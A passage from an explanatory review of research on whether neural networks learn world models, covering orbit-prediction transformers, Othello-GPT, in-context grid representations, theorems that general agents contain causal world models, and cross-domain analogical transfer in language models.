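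R-IB is below 1 because the network gave a and b different answers on the fourth dataset. The two inputs share a state, so the network must have used some other difference between them and treated one state as two. D-IB is low because the network often gave the same answer in both states, as it would if it merged them. But even a perfect learner would average about 0.5, because labels decided by a coin toss match in two states half the time. Only the gap between 0.375 and 0.5 suggests merging, and with four datasets a gap that small could be luck. Both scores are needed because a network that always answered 1 would have a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, so the raw values in this example can't be compared with theirs.

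### Accurate orbits and false laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues' main test case was planetary motion. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions without explaining them. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also applies to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of planetary positions. Its predictions were almost perfect on systems it had not seen, with an R² above 0.9999. They wanted to know whether it had also learned anything like Newton's law.

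In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a solar system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets whose labels were simple functions of this state, and trained a copy of the network on each. The copies often made similar predictions for solar systems in very different states, and different predictions for solar systems in nearly identical states.

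They also trained the network to predict the force itself, which Newton's law gives as

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. To see what law the network's predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five random samples of solar systems, which they called galaxies, and got five different formulas. Three of them were

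F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

F ∝ cos(cos(e^{m₂}))

Two of these formulas do not include distance. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, however poorly the numbers fit any simple law, so we should not conclude that the network contained these ones. More importantly, the formulas changed from one sample to the next. The same search returned Newton's law for all five galaxies when Vafa and colleagues ran it on a simple predictor that had access to the true masses and distances.

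A small planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the network could not learn it from a record of positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true force values from each test system in the training data. Only the distance varied over the rest of that system's orbit. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions depend on both masses, and the search returned F ∝ m₁/e^r. In this formula the force at least weakens with distance, but the formula is still wrong.

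In a smaller experiment, three chatbots from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were given a planet's positions and ten true force values, and asked for the remaining forces. Most of their answers were poor. Newton's law was certainly in their training text, but the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the experiment partly tested whether the models would recognise them as forces.

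### Why a shorter memory led to Newton's law

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to choices Vafa and colleagues had made in setting up the training. The first was to divide each coordinate into 7,000 bins and give each bin its own token. The network starts with a random vector for every token, so it has to learn from the data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues found that it had only partly done so. A linear probe of the trained network's token vectors recovered the true coordinates with an R² of about 0.86. Without an accurate map of space, the network could not accurately calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

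Using fewer bins helps, as does more data. In simpler experiments with a point moving back and forth along a line, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the learned map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33)

where D is the number of training tokens and V is the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires more than twice as much data to keep the map equally good. The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as plain numbers, so that nearby points start out with similar inputs.

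Vafa and colleagues had found that plain numbers worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. When a network predicts a whole orbit, it uses each prediction as input for the next, and small errors build up until the planet flies off or falls into the sun. To prevent this, they added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, plain numbers gave better predictions than bins at every training set size.

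These two changes produced a network that fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. With 100 past positions as input, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with an R² of about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues restricted the input to the last two positions, the R² for the force rose to about 0.999 and the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

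A short approximation shows why the restriction has this effect. Over a small time step Δt, a planet's next position is

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt²

where a(t) is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the planet in a straight line. A network that sees only two positions cannot fit an ellipse to them, so to predict how far the path bends it has to work out the acceleration.

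This result shows that Vafa and colleagues did not find a general limit on what transformers can learn. But Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they already knew that Newton's equation needs exactly two. Their task was also easier because it had one planet at a time and the sun's mass never changed, so the network only had to learn how force depends on distance. Their evidence comes from linear probes, whereas the inductive bias probe tests whether a network uses the force when it learns a new task.

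A developer who selected networks by their predictions would not have chosen the network with the deeper theory either. The network that fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, made more accurate long-range predictions than the one that computed forces, as Newton did, because a curve through 100 points is less sensitive to noise.

### Othello-GPT as a bag of heuristics

Vafa and colleagues also applied their probe to two simpler worlds. In the first, a walker moves left or right along a line of up to five positions. The networks did well with two positions and worse as the number grew. With five positions, a transformer scored 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB, while an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

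The second world was Othello. A transformer that had learned to play legal moves scored 0.70 for R-IB and 0.62 for D-IB, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for a transformer that started the test with random weights. Learning Othello therefore didn't make this network more likely to treat games as alike when they led to the same board. It raised R-IB in four other types of network, but D-IB fell in all five.

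These results are compatible with the linear probes that read almost every square from Othello-GPT, because the two methods measure different things. An ordinary probe is trained on many labelled boards to find the board in the network's activity. In the inductive bias probe, the network itself is trained on only 100 labelled games. It could use any feature of those games, and it tended to use features other than the board. A network can therefore have a representation, and even use it to choose moves, without relying on it to learn a new task.

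The networks favoured something closer to the set of legal moves. Two different boards can allow the same moves, and the transformer was more likely to give such boards the same label. Its D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards that shared their legal moves and 0.63 for pairs that did not. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to draw the board, the drawings often had discs of the wrong colour but still allowed exactly the right moves. Networks don't always merge situations that allow the same next moves, since the small networks trained on grid walks kept places apart even when the next prediction didn't require it.

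Learning to predict Othello moves still helped with related tasks. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to identify whether black or white had more discs, the transformer that had already learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had not.

A 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics", examined how the network internally works out the state of the board. Vafa and colleagues cite it, along with a similar study of arithmetic, as finding separate heuristics rather than a coherent world model. The rule for flipping discs in Othello is the same everywhere on the board, so a programmer would write it once and apply it to every square in all eight directions. A bag of heuristics would contain separate rules for separate places. One rule might cover only the case in which a player has just moved to A1, B1 holds an opposing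 disc and C1 holds one of the player's own, so that B1 changes colour. The same pattern one row down would need another rule.

A large enough bag of such rules could get every square right, so this finding fits the evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it. The edits that produced impossible boards do not rule out a bag of rules either, because a local rule about A1, B1 and C1 gives the correct answer whatever the rest of the board looks like. But the bag contains no single general rule for how discs flip. If the board were larger, a network that relied on the bag would have no rules for the new squares, whereas a network with one general procedure could apply that procedure to them.

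### Representations that a network builds but does not use

The networks discussed so far learned their representations during training, but a language model can also build one from its prompt, without any change to its weights. Suppose a researcher places 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid, moves at random between neighbouring squares, and gives the model only the list of words visited. If the list is long enough, the model's internal representations of the words take on the layout of the grid, so that words from neighbouring squares have similar representations.

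*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four openly available models, of 4 to 27 billion parameters, could use this layout. When the list of words formed the start of the model's own response, the models reliably continued it with a neighbouring word. When the list was in the user's message, so that a few formatting tokens came between it and the answer, they did much worse, even though their representations of the grid were just as good.

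In a harder task, the prompt continued after the walk with several examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below it, and then gave a new word to pair. The best accuracy was about 40%, on the smaller grid. Some models passed 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues found that the models' representations of the words encoded the grid less strongly when those words reappeared in the examples. They call such representations "inert". GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which could reason at length before answering, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids.

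Seven months later, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) showed in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* that the same kind of model can do the task after seeing it done. They started the prompt with worked puzzles, each with its own walk, examples of the rule and an answer. The words were in different places in every puzzle, so a model could not copy an answer from an earlier one. Accuracy rose in nine models from seven families, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% after 32 demonstrations without writing out any reasoning. Demonstrations on grids of a different shape also helped.

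However, a model can do fairly well on this task without using the grid. On the four-by-four grid, six example pairs and the new word account for 13 of the 16 words, none of which can be the answer. A model that learns to rule them out has a one-in-three chance of being right. To measure this effect, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the walk in the final puzzle, which destroys the information about which words are neighbours. Small models' accuracy barely fell, so they must have been relying largely on elimination. The three commercial models did clearly worse with a shuffled walk. Even among answers that were one of the three remaining words, demonstrations raised accuracy above one in three.

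Matsutani and colleagues found evidence that the models used the grid more when given demonstrations. They removed the part of a model's activity from which a probe could read the layout and, in a separate test, an unrelated part of the same size. They did this with no demonstrations and with 16, for three models on five kinds of grid. In all 15 combinations, demonstrations increased the damage from removing the layout relative to the damage from removing the unrelated part, and 12 of the increases were statistically significant. Probes could read the layout equally well with or without demonstrations, but the demonstrations changed where in the model's activity the layout was and apparently made it easier for later steps to use.

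Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar with three worked puzzles and seen little improvement, but they kept every word in the same place throughout. Together, the two studies suggest that a model's failure to use a representation on one prompt is weak evidence that the model cannot use that representation.

### What Marcus and Mitchell argued in 2025

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, argued in 2025 that large language models fail to build robust models of the world. He means stable internal records of the things in some part of the world, which a system updates as those things change. In one of his examples, a chatbot could recite the rules of chess and still propose an illegal move.

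Results from 2026 count against the broadest version of this claim. The largest models in Drożdż and Heilbron's story experiment, for example, kept track of objects almost perfectly, and Matsutani and colleagues' interventions suggest that models can also build a layout from a prompt and use it. Marcus's complaint about robustness has held up better. The network trained on shortest taxi routes gave nearly perfect directions until someone forced it off course, and the models that Lepori and colleagues tested lost track of a grid when a few formatting tokens came in between.

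The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is more cautious. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), she describes a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to play Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. The network seemed highly skilled, but its performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle a few pixels up or down the screen, a change that would hardly trouble a person. Mitchell concludes that the network had learned pixel patterns specific to the original game and had no general concept of a paddle, a ball or a brick.

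Mitchell does not assume that large language models work the same way. She ranks models from worse to better on a scale borrowed from Jacob Andreas of MIT and illustrated with the solar system. The lowest step is a look-up table of memorised answers. The next is a map, which shows where the planets are, followed by an orrery, a mechanical model whose planets move. The highest is a simulator, which includes the causes of motion and can therefore be used to work out, for example, how Earth's orbit would change if the sun were 5% heavier. Mitchell thought that language models had something like maps and perhaps, in tracking the events of a story, something like orreries. She knew of little evidence for simulators. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), she reviews the Othello research, including the bag of heuristics, and concludes that claims of abstract world models in language models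 are "not yet supported by strong evidence".

Liu and colleagues' two networks closely match the top of this scale. The one that fitted ellipses is an orrery. The one that computed forces has part of what a simulator needs, and it shows that a transformer trained only on prediction can represent a cause of motion. But the sun in its training data always had the same mass, so it could not learn what a heavier sun would do. It is also a small network trained only on orbits, so Mitchell's doubt about simulators in language models still stands.

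The Breakout network practised with the paddle at only one height, so a rule about particular pixels earned as many points as a more general rule about the paddle and the ball. The later experiments suggest that more varied training might have changed what it learned. The taxi and Othello networks trained on wandering routes and random games kept working after forced detours, while those trained on purposeful routes and games did not. If the same holds for games like Breakout, a network that had practised with the paddle at many heights would have had to learn how the ball moves relative to the paddle, because no fixed pattern of pixels would have worked at every height.

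## Must an agent that copes with many tasks contain a world model?

The experiments on Othello and taxi routes studied particular networks, so they leave open whether a system could do well at many tasks without a world model, as Rodney Brooks hoped. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems that rule this out, provided that the tasks vary enough. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that can reach many different goals in an environment that stays the same. Both proofs show that an observer can work out how the environment behaves from the agent's choices alone.

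### Why causal relations survive change

Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have flu. Fever occurs in 80% of the patients with flu and 10% of the others, so 47% of feverish patients have flu. Then an epidemic raises the share of patients with flu to 50%, and now 89% of feverish patients have it. A doctor who had memorised 47% would be badly wrong, but one who knew how often flu causes fever could calculate the new figure, because the epidemic doesn't change what flu does to a patient.

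A causal Bayesian network expresses this idea mathematically. It is a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and it splits the joint probability of all the variables into one factor per variable:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the direct causes of vᵢ. An intervention replaces the factors of the variables it acts on and leaves the other factors unchanged. The epidemic replaces P(flu) but not P(fever | flu). We could also write the same probabilities as P(fever) · P(flu | fever), but then the epidemic would change both factors.

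This is why causal relations are good candidates for invariant relationships, though some changes do alter them. A drug that lowers everyone's temperature, for example, would change P(fever | flu). The advantage of a causal model is that only the parts describing what changed need updating. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) found that a causal model adapted much faster when the intervention was on the cause, as in the epidemic.

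*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared models with and without a causal graph in multi-agent environments. The graph helped when the models could observe only part of the environment or when the layout changed, but it made no direct difference when they could observe everything.

### Good decisions under changing conditions

Richens and Everitt asked whether an agent could adapt to such changes without causal knowledge. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a particular treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot experiment on the patients to learn its effects, and must judge their risks correctly from the start.

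They measured the agent's performance by its regret δ, which is the difference between the best possible expected score and the agent's own. They required low regret under every local intervention, meaning one that changes a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value. They also required it under every mixture, in which chance decides which intervention happens. Given an agent that meets this standard, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal network whose probabilities P′ satisfy

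|P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ)

The error limit γ(δ) is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The network includes every variable that directly or indirectly influences the score, although an imperfect agent's choices may not reveal the weakest causal links.

To see how the reconstruction works in the clinic, imagine giving flu to a fraction f of the patients, clearing it from the rest, and asking the agent to diagnose someone with a fever. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a perfect agent switches from "no flu" to "flu" when f passes one ninth. At that point the two diagnoses are equally likely to be right, so fever must be eight times as common with flu as without it. The observer learns this ratio from the agent's diagnoses alone, without seeing any patients. With enough switching points, the observer can work out the whole network. *An Illustrated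 Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* explains that this is possible because, to control the score, the agent must know how the score's direct causes affect it, how their causes affect them, and so on.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because anything an agent needs to cope with known changes it also needs for unknown ones. Other assumptions narrow the theorem's scope. The agent must cope with interventions on every relevant variable, including those it cannot observe. Its decision must not affect the outcome on which it is scored, so the theorem covers diagnosis but not treatment, though Richens and Everitt expect it could be extended. The theorem also fails in rare, finely balanced environments where a variable has no effect on the expected score.

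Richens and Everitt use "new domain" to mean a changed environment with the same set of variables as the original. Chess and programming have different variables, so the theorem doesn't imply that an agent that adapts well within chess has learned anything useful for programming.

### How either-or goals reveal a probability

Richens and colleagues studied agents whose actions do affect their environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P_ss′(a). The agent can reach any state from any other, always sees the current state, and never chooses at random. It receives a goal as input, which may be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

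The theorem applies to an agent that succeeds at every goal up to depth n with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. An observer can then estimate each transition probability from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

|P̂_ss′(a) − P_ss′(a)| ≤ √( 2·P_ss′(a)·(1 − P_ss′(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

P̂ is the estimate, P is the true probability, and δ is now a failure rate relative to the best possible agent. The estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable or handles deeper goals. Even an agent that fails often must encode accurate probabilities if it meets this standard for deep enough goals.

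Consider a robot and a door that is either open or shut. Pushing a shut door opens it with probability 0.3, which the observer doesn't know, and pulling it does nothing. Pulling an open door shuts it, and pushing it does nothing. The door starts open, and the observer offers the robot a choice of two goals:

- Push first. Then, in ten attempts at pushing the shut door, open it at most k times.
- Pull first. Then, in ten attempts at pushing the shut door, open it more than k times.

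The first action only shows which goal the robot has chosen. It then makes its ten attempts, shutting the door again whenever it opens. The observer repeats the offer with larger and larger values of k.

| k | Chance of opening the door at most k times | Chance of opening it more than k times | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Pull |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Pull |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Pull |
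| 3 | 65% | 35% | Push |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Push |

A perfect robot switches at k* = 3. With N attempts, the procedure estimates the probability as (k* − ½)/N, where k* − ½ is the midpoint between the last k before the switch and the first k after it. With 10 attempts, the estimate is 2.5/10 = 0.25, while the true value is 0.3. With 100 attempts, the robot switches at k* = 30 and the estimate is 0.295. A goal with N attempts has a depth of 2N + 1, so the theorem's error limits are about 0.14 for 10 attempts and 0.05 for 100.

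A less reliable robot's choices give a less precise estimate. If δ is 0.5, the robot may choose the worse goal whenever that goal is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could therefore switch at 2, 3 or 4, giving estimates from 0.15 to 0.35. The estimate can also miss rare events. With ten attempts, a perfect robot would make the same choices whether a door opens once in a hundred pushes or never.

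The observer reconstructs the whole environment by repeating the procedure for every combination of starting state, action and next state. The observer needs only a small set of goals to estimate each probability, so an agent that has learned the right few goals already encodes enough information, in principle, to plan for any other goal in the same environment.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the next step needs no such model. To maximise the chance that a shut door is open one step from now, the robot only has to know that pushing works better than pulling. It makes the same choice whether pushing works 30% or 90% of the time, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the probability.

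### Objections to the choice of goals

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of their procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. For the deepest goals, the average error was 0.155 when the agents had learned from 500 steps of experience, and 0.031 when they had learned from 10,000. The procedure worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. But the agents were built with an explicit world model and consulted it to choose their actions. The experiment therefore tested whether the procedure can recover a model known to be there, not whether agents without a built-in model acquire one.

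*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, if δ is below one half. The theorem needs this limit because an agent that chose between the two goals by tossing a coin would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals suffice for agents that don't act at random. For the door, one such goal would be to choose between r successes in a row and s failures in a row. The error then shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, faster than the original theorem's 1/√n.

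The same paper shows that the goals require little of the agent. They don't penalise delay, so after its first action the robot could push and pull at random and still eventually complete its ten attempts. It needs to know something about the door only for its first choice, which it can make using one probability and some arithmetic. Cifuentes notes that the theorem might be false if the agent also had to be quick.

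Oddly, his extension to agents that cannot see the whole environment holds even for a blindfolded agent, because the goals refer to the true states. Such an agent could achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the blindfolded agent could perform perfectly while knowing nothing about the world.

More ordinary goals reveal much less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an agent that maximises a single reward, which depends on the state of the environment. If an observer starts with no idea which environment the agent is in, learning the agent's best policy provides exactly

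n · log₂ m bits

of information, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. For the door this is two bits. Suppose that the robot earns reward whenever the door is open. It pushes in both states, which tells the observer that pushing is the better action in each but not how often it works. Transition probabilities are real numbers, so no finite number of bits can specify them exactly. A LessWrong post explaining the result adds that finding information about the world in an agent's actions is a long way from showing that the agent's internal structure deserves the name "world model".

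This last objection also applies to the theorem of Richens and colleagues, and they accept part of the objection. They say they have shown that the agent's choices encode a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem, although no part of it would represent the door. So would a large enough bag of local heuristics that got every choice right. Real networks have too little space for a table of that size to be practical, but that argument is separate from the theorem.

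The dispute is partly about definitions. Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers use "world model" for anything from a video generator to a policy that contains a model only implicitly. Richens and colleagues count as a world model any approximation of the transition probabilities that an observer can derive from the policy. Millière and Buckner's stricter definition concerns what is inside the network, so researchers still need probes and interventions to test whether an agent meets it.

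The theorems also don't show what an agent wants. In the door example, the observer gives the robot goals, then uses those goals and the robot's choices to work out how the door behaves. Inferring a goal from behaviour is the reverse problem, and it requires knowing how the environment works. Richens and Everitt also proved that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any score that depends on its variables. An agent could therefore use the same model whether it wants the door open, wants it shut, or wants whatever earns it reward.

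### When does training recover the hidden variables?

A competent agent may need a model, but training might fail to produce a competent agent. Another group of theorems gives conditions under which training leads a network to the true variables behind its data. This is difficult because many sets of variables can fit the data equally well. Suppose two hidden variables, z₁ and z₂, record whether a door is open and whether a light is on, each as +1 or −1. A network could represent z₁ and z₂, or it could represent z₁ and the product z₁z₂, which shows whether the two values match. Both representations contain the same information.

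In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025), a bias toward simple solutions breaks such ties. The paper measures a function's complexity by its degree, the largest number of variables multiplied together in any one term. With the true variables, "is the light on?" has degree 1 and "do they match?" has degree 2. With the alternative variables, the degrees are swapped, because z₂ = z₁ · (z₁z₂). Which representation is simpler therefore depends on which questions the network has to answer.

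Zhang and colleagues proved that a low-degree bias does not favor recovering the hidden variables when a learner trains on just one task, because solving the task directly is never more complex than recovering the variables and then using them. With many tasks, the learner can recover the variables once and reuse them. This lowers the total complexity when the reductions across tasks add up to more than d², where d is the number of hidden variables.

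Many tasks are still not enough to recover the true variables if they are drawn evenly from all possible tasks, because every representation makes some tasks easier and others harder, and the differences cancel out. But if tasks that are simple in terms of the true variables are even slightly more common, the simplest solution recovers those variables exactly as the number of tasks grows without limit, except that it may reorder them or swap +1 and −1.

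This is a precise reason to expect varied training to produce better world models, as it seemed to do for taxi routes and Othello. However, it assumes that most tasks are simple in terms of the world's true variables. The proof also requires some tasks whose answer is a single variable, although Zhang and colleagues suspect that this condition can often be dropped. It also assumes that training finds the simplest solution, and that the same functions are simple for the network's architecture to represent. In one of their experiments, transformers predicted the motion of thrown and colliding objects. The standard transformer fitted its training data almost perfectly, but adding components better suited to polynomials reduced the error for speeds and sizes outside the training range.

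*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves a similar result for hidden variables that vary continuously, such as position and speed. LeJEPA trains a network to produce similar representations for pairs of related observations, such as two frames of a video. To stop the network from representing everything identically, it also requires the representations as a whole to follow a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in many dimensions.

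In the world that they assume, the hidden variables z are independent of one another and also follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Between one frame and the next they change according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · η

where η is random Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the frames. The network sees only a scrambled, nonlinear version of z. Let h(z) be its representation once we include the scrambling. Training minimises the average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖², and Klindt and colleagues proved that the minimum occurs only when

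h(z) = Qz

where Q is a rotation or reflection.

The proof works because nonlinear features are harder to predict from one frame to the next. Any representation can be split into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-order parts, whose correlations between frames are ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on. If ρ is 0.9, the first three are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any nonlinear part makes the representations of consecutive frames differ more, so training removes it. If training stops slightly short of the minimum, the recovery is slightly inaccurate.

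The guarantee depends on the Gaussian assumption. Klindt and colleagues considered all worlds in which the hidden variables are independent, keep the same distribution over time, and change by adding random noise to a predictable value. They proved that the Gaussian is the only distribution of these variables for which every best solution is linear. For other distributions, the network may still recover the variables, but possibly in a stretched or bent form that a linear probe could not read exactly.

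Even in the Gaussian case, the network recovers the variables only up to a rotation, so one of its outputs might mix position with speed. Klindt and colleagues proved that planning with the rotated variables works as well as planning with the true ones, but only when the cost function doesn't change under rotation. A cost function that depended on speed alone would change, so someone would have to translate it into the network's coordinates. *DSReg* (2026) aims to remove this ambiguity by recovering each variable separately, up to order and sign.

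The theorem cannot explain why a linear probe recovers the board state so well from Othello-GPT's activations, because the squares of an Othello board are neither Gaussian nor independent and the network was not trained in the way the theorem assumes. No comparable guarantee covers a language model trained on ordinary text.

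## Does an abstract relation learned in one domain work in another?

The theorems about competent agents do not cover transfer between domains with different variables, such as chess and noughts and crosses. So only experiments can show whether a network could use what it learned about forks in one game to play the other. The simplest experiments use two invented domains, because researchers then know exactly what the two have in common.

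### Two invented domains with the same relations

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a network on facts about two sets of ten meaningless entities. Each entity in the first set has a relation to every other, written as a three-token fact such as "a r7 c". Each also has a counterpart in the second set, and the counterparts are related in the same way. If a′ and c′ are the counterparts of a and c, then "a′ r7 c′" is also a fact. A token, f, links counterparts, as in "a f a′". The training data included 90% of these links, and the network then had to supply the missing ones.

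The training data also included chains of two relations. If "a r7 c" and "c r2 b" are facts, following r7 and then r2 from a leads to b. A single-layer transformer first fitted the training facts, then learned to follow chains it had not seen, and only later found the missing counterparts.

By the time the network could find counterparts, its embeddings, the vectors that stand for its tokens, had similar layouts in the two sets, and the network got from one set to the other by addition:

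e_t ≈ e_s + f

Here e_s is the vector for the entity in the question, f is the vector for the linking token, and e_t is the vector for the counterpart.

The real vectors had 128 numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a is at (0,0), b at (1,0) and c at (0,2), and training has placed a′ at (5,1) and b′ at (6,1). Both known pairs differ by (5,1), so f is (5,1), and adding it to c gives (5,3). Training did not include "c f c′", so this answer is right only if c′ is already at (5,3). Training on the facts about relations can place it there. In the first set, r7 leads from a to c, a step of (0,2). If r7 means the same step in the second set, it leads from a′ at (5,1) to c′ at (5,3).

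Minegishi and colleagues tracked the alignment of the two sets with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ A_ij · ‖h_i − h_j‖²

where h_i is the embedding of entity i, and A_ij is 1 if i and j are counterparts and 0 otherwise. The energy fell substantially before the network began to find the missing counterparts. However, it measures only how close counterparts are, and the addition also requires every pair to differ in the same direction. They therefore also measured how closely the difference between counterparts pointed in the direction of f, and this rose together with accuracy. Most of this evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge, and interventions on the embeddings would be a stronger test.

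Several changes to the training stopped the network from finding counterparts, although it could still follow new chains of relations:

| Change to the training | Follows new chains | Finds missing counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 relation labels instead of 10,000 | Yes | No |
| 90% of the links held out | Yes | No |
| Weight decay of 1.0, a strong pull on all weights towards zero | Yes | No |
| Many relation facts removed | Yes | No |

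The number of labels matters because the network has to recognise an entity by its relations. Ten entities form 90 ordered pairs, so with 10,000 labels almost every pair has a unique label. With 100, many pairs share a label, so an entity's place in the arrangement is harder to identify. Accuracy also fell steadily as Minegishi and colleagues replaced more of the second set's relations with random ones. With 1,000 labels, the network learned to find counterparts but lost the ability as training continued. Networks of width 128 or 256 succeeded more often than those of width 64 or 512, so larger networks were not reliably better.

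The network seems to have used the relations to find the missing link. In the standard set-up only one of the ten links is missing, so the network could in principle have found it by elimination. But elimination would work equally well with few labels or with mismatched relations, and the network did badly in both cases. It also succeeded with 50 entities in each set.

A more serious limitation is that both sets use the same tokens for their relations. The shared label "r7" already links a relation in one domain to its counterpart in the other, so the network does not have to learn that they are alike. By contrast, a list of chess or noughts-and-crosses moves contains no label for a double threat. When Minegishi and colleagues left out the linking token f, the task became harder and the final accuracy fell, but the relations kept their shared labels.

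They found similar signs in language models trained on ordinary text. They described two small sets of entities in a prompt and asked Gemma 2, an open model from Google, for a missing counterpart. As the model processed the prompt, the representations of counterparts grew closer together in its later layers, and the probability of the right answer rose. The 2-billion-parameter version gave the right answer a probability of 74%. This fell to 27% when the relations had longer labels, and to 9% when the entities were plain numbers without brackets. The relations were the same in all three prompts, so the model's use of them depended heavily on notation.

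### Moving a time interval from hours to months

Researchers can test more directly whether two domains share a representation by moving it from one to the other. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, did this with questions about months and hours. In one prompt, a conference is scheduled between January 13 and March 13, which is the same length of time as between May 13 and a month that the model has to supply. If the three given months are A, B and C, the interval is γ = B − A and the answer is D = C + γ, counting around a cycle of 12. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, had the right month among its top three predictions 85% of the time.

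Arora and colleagues ran every combination of three months and split the model's activity into parts. The part that depends jointly on the first two months is

h_AB = E_C[φ] − μ − h_A − h_B

where φ is the activity at the last token, E_C averages it over all values of the third month, μ is the overall average, and h_A and h_B are the effects of the first two months separately. In the middle layers, this joint part depended mainly on the interval between the two months. Removing it at around layer 15 sharply reduced accuracy. The joint parts for the other two pairs of months reflected the intervals between those months just as neatly, yet removing them made little difference. The model represented all three intervals and used only one.

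Arora and colleagues then removed the joint part from a question about months and inserted the corresponding part from a question about clock times. This recovered much of the accuracy the model had lost. They also inserted parts for different intervals. In the example, replacing a two-month interval with a six-hour one should move the answer from July towards November. Such replacements shifted the model's answers in much the same way as changes made using months alone.

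This is causal evidence that one internal component works with two vocabularies. But hours and months may not be very different domains, since both are cycles of 12 that people routinely number. Arora and colleagues cite a study that found that Llama-3.1-8B solves such problems by ordinary base-10 addition. The model may turn both questions into the same sum, which would explain why parts can be swapped between them. The part that encodes the final answer transferred less well, to a degree that varied with the model and the pair of domains.

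### Concepts shared across languages, and rules about placeholders

Large language models represent many concepts in the same way in several languages, even though the languages have almost no words in common. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features (patterns of activity that respond to recognisable concepts) for smallness, oppositeness and largeness were active in all three languages, along with others specific to each language. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", the model gave a synonym for "small" in the language of the prompt. The proportion of features shared between French and English was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

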